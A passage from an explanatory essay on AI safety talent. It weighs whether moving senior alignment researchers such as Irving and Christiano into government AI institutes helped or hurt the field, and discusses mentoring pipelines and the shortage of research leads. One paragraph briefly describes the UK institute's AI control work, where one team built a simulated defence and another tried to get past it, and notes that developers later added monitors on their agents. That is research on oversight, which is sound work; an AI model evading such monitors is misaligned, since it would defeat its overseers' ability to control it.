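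A very active mentor would be harder to replace. Neel Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and, while staying at Google DeepMind, has helped to staff the UK government's institute, where two of his former students now lead teams. Alan Cooney, previously an investment consultant and start-up founder, studied under him in 2022 and went on to lead the institute's work on autonomous systems, according to MATS's *Alan Cooney*. By 2026 Cooney had fellows of his own. Joseph Bloom leads research on whether people can understand and monitor what a model is doing, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*.

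Cooney's career is also good evidence that the institute could turn fairly new researchers into leaders, and so is Asa Cooper Stickland's. Cooper Stickland was a postdoctoral researcher in New York and a MATS fellow before he joined the red team, and he has since mentored for MATS and two similar schemes, SPAR and Pivotal.

Neither institute appears to have published how many junior researchers it has trained or where they went next. A few later careers are public. Jay Bailey, who had tested frontier models at the UK institute, moved to the nonprofit Arcadia Impact (MATS, *Jay Bailey*). Pfau and Holness-Tofts helped to found Resolution. Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist rather than a researcher, left this autumn to run the Cooperative AI Foundation (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). They all went to nonprofits, but most of these records come from nonprofits, so anyone who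 left for an AI company would be much harder to find.

### The shortage of research leads

Employers say they can't find enough people who can direct research. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, who described a shortage of senior people to supervise beginners, even at organisations that had the money to hire. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so these organisations mostly hire people who already need very little supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reached a similar conclusion from a smaller set of interviews.

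MATS's types of technical researcher include "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, and "connectors", who create new agendas. Its 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, found that connectors are hard to train because they need long periods of study and debate. In 2025 employers still mainly wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. Irving and Christiano are connectors, so their time may be more valuable to the field now than when they left.

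The number of beginners makes the shortage worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three for every full-time technical safety researcher in the 2025 count. Many of them will need a supervisor for years. Supervising them is a much bigger commitment than mentoring a MATS fellow for ten or twelve weeks with help from the programme's staff. This probably explains how the field can have too many volunteer mentors and too few supervisors.

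This evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and much of the other published material also comes from MATS or its staff. Employers in most fields would also like more experienced applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes for the belief that AI safety has too few founders, though its author suspects the belief is true.

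Resolution's founders are unusually frank about the problem. They say a shortage of experienced researchers who could help start new organisations is one of the things holding back funding for alignment, and they accept that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. They don't currently plan to hire early-career researchers who would need substantial mentoring, and they admit that this could reduce opportunities for that group. They are asking for ideas, such as temporary posts where younger researchers could pursue their own agendas, and are talking to organisations that focus on training.

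Irving's return to independent research may therefore be a bigger loss for beginners than his move into government was. At the UK institute he advised teams that took fellows, and he told people early in their careers that there were few better places to work. His new organisation wants people who have already had that training. Other groups are trying to fill the gap. In August MATS (2026) announced a residency to support researchers with ambitious agendas for six months to two years, and ARC still takes visitors who are new to the field.

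### Why it is hard to assign credit or blame

Officials rarely publish the advice they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether Irving's or Christiano's advice was good or whether anyone followed it. What the field lost is also partly unknown, because nobody can tell which papers Irving would have written outside government or which theorists would have joined a larger ARC.

Even public events can be hard to trace to a cause. When the UK institute began to study AI control, no developer had defences against its own models, so the researchers had to invent some. One team designed a simulated defence and another tried to get past it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their AI agents do. *Reflections on AISI* mentions this as a welcome change but doesn't take credit. The institute may well have helped, but researchers at several other organisations, including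 Anthropic, were working on control too.

The institutes might have hired other people instead of Irving and Christiano. Gal was already a research director in London when Irving arrived, and the US institute could have looked for another technical lead at METR or in universities. If the next-best candidate would have done nearly as well, the governments gained little from hiring Irving or Christiano in particular. The organisations they left may likewise have lost little, if a colleague did nearly as well in their place.

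A shortage of senior researchers makes both effects larger. If few people can lead alignment research, ARC and DeepMind would have struggled to replace their leaders, but the institutes would have struggled just as much to find anyone as good. The employer interviews therefore suggest that the moves mattered a lot, but they don't settle whether the moves were a mistake.

Any harm from the departures may appear only later, because ARC and the DeepMind debate researchers were both building on their former leaders' earlier ideas. Now that both men have returned to independent research, it will be almost impossible to separate the late effects of their absence from the effects of their return.

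### The argument that the moves cost too much

A critic of the moves can argue that alignment research lost two of the few people who could start something new, at a time when it had plenty of beginners and, as it turned out, plenty of money. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If the field had only five years left in the spring of 2024, Irving and Christiano were away for more than two of those years.

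Irving, for example, might have founded an organization like Resolution in 2024. Resolution secured its grant so quickly that funding might not have been an obstacle then, and with a two-year head start he might already have the large staff he now hopes to recruit.

However, if Irving had stayed out of government, he probably wouldn't have founded Resolution in 2024, when he still underrated independent research. He would more likely have spent two more years at DeepMind. Resolution's founders also think AI systems became good enough to run experiments only after coding agents improved rapidly in late 2025. And one of their main reasons for joining forces was that the institute's alignment team and Timaeus had already worked well together, so Irving's time in government helped to produce Resolution.

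That reply works less well for Christiano, because he already had an independent group and could have spent those two years expanding it, as he set out to do when he returned.

### The argument that they were worth it

Supporters of the moves can point out that a researcher adds more in a place where nobody has similar expertise. In June 2023 the UK government's technology department had one official with frontier AI experience, while the alignment field had hundreds of researchers. The field gave up about 1.5% of its leads' time, on the rough figures above, which was a small loss compared with the benefit of helping two governments learn to test the most advanced models in the world. Speed also mattered, particularly in the United States, where a slower start would have run into the change of administration.

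In Britain, alignment research also gained from the Alignment Project, which has funded 60 projects. If each adds one researcher-year that would otherwise have gone to another subject, the total is more than 12 times the 4.8 years that Irving, Christiano and Krueger spent in government. A newcomer's year isn't equivalent to one of Irving's, and he didn't create the fund alone. But even if the comparison overstates the gain by a factor of ten, the field would still have gained slightly more than it lost.

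These gains may not last. The US centre no longer publishes its evaluations, the UK institute has lost much of its alignment leadership, and a second round of the Alignment Project looks unlikely this year. There is also no clear case of a developer holding back a model because of either institute's tests. A private funder such as Coefficient Giving might have paid for the same grants.

Some of the British gains don't depend on Irving staying, though. The grants are already paying for research, Cooney and Bloom are still leading teams, and anyone can use the published safety cases. The lasting value of Christiano's two years depends on whether the US centre still runs good tests and whether officials act on the results.
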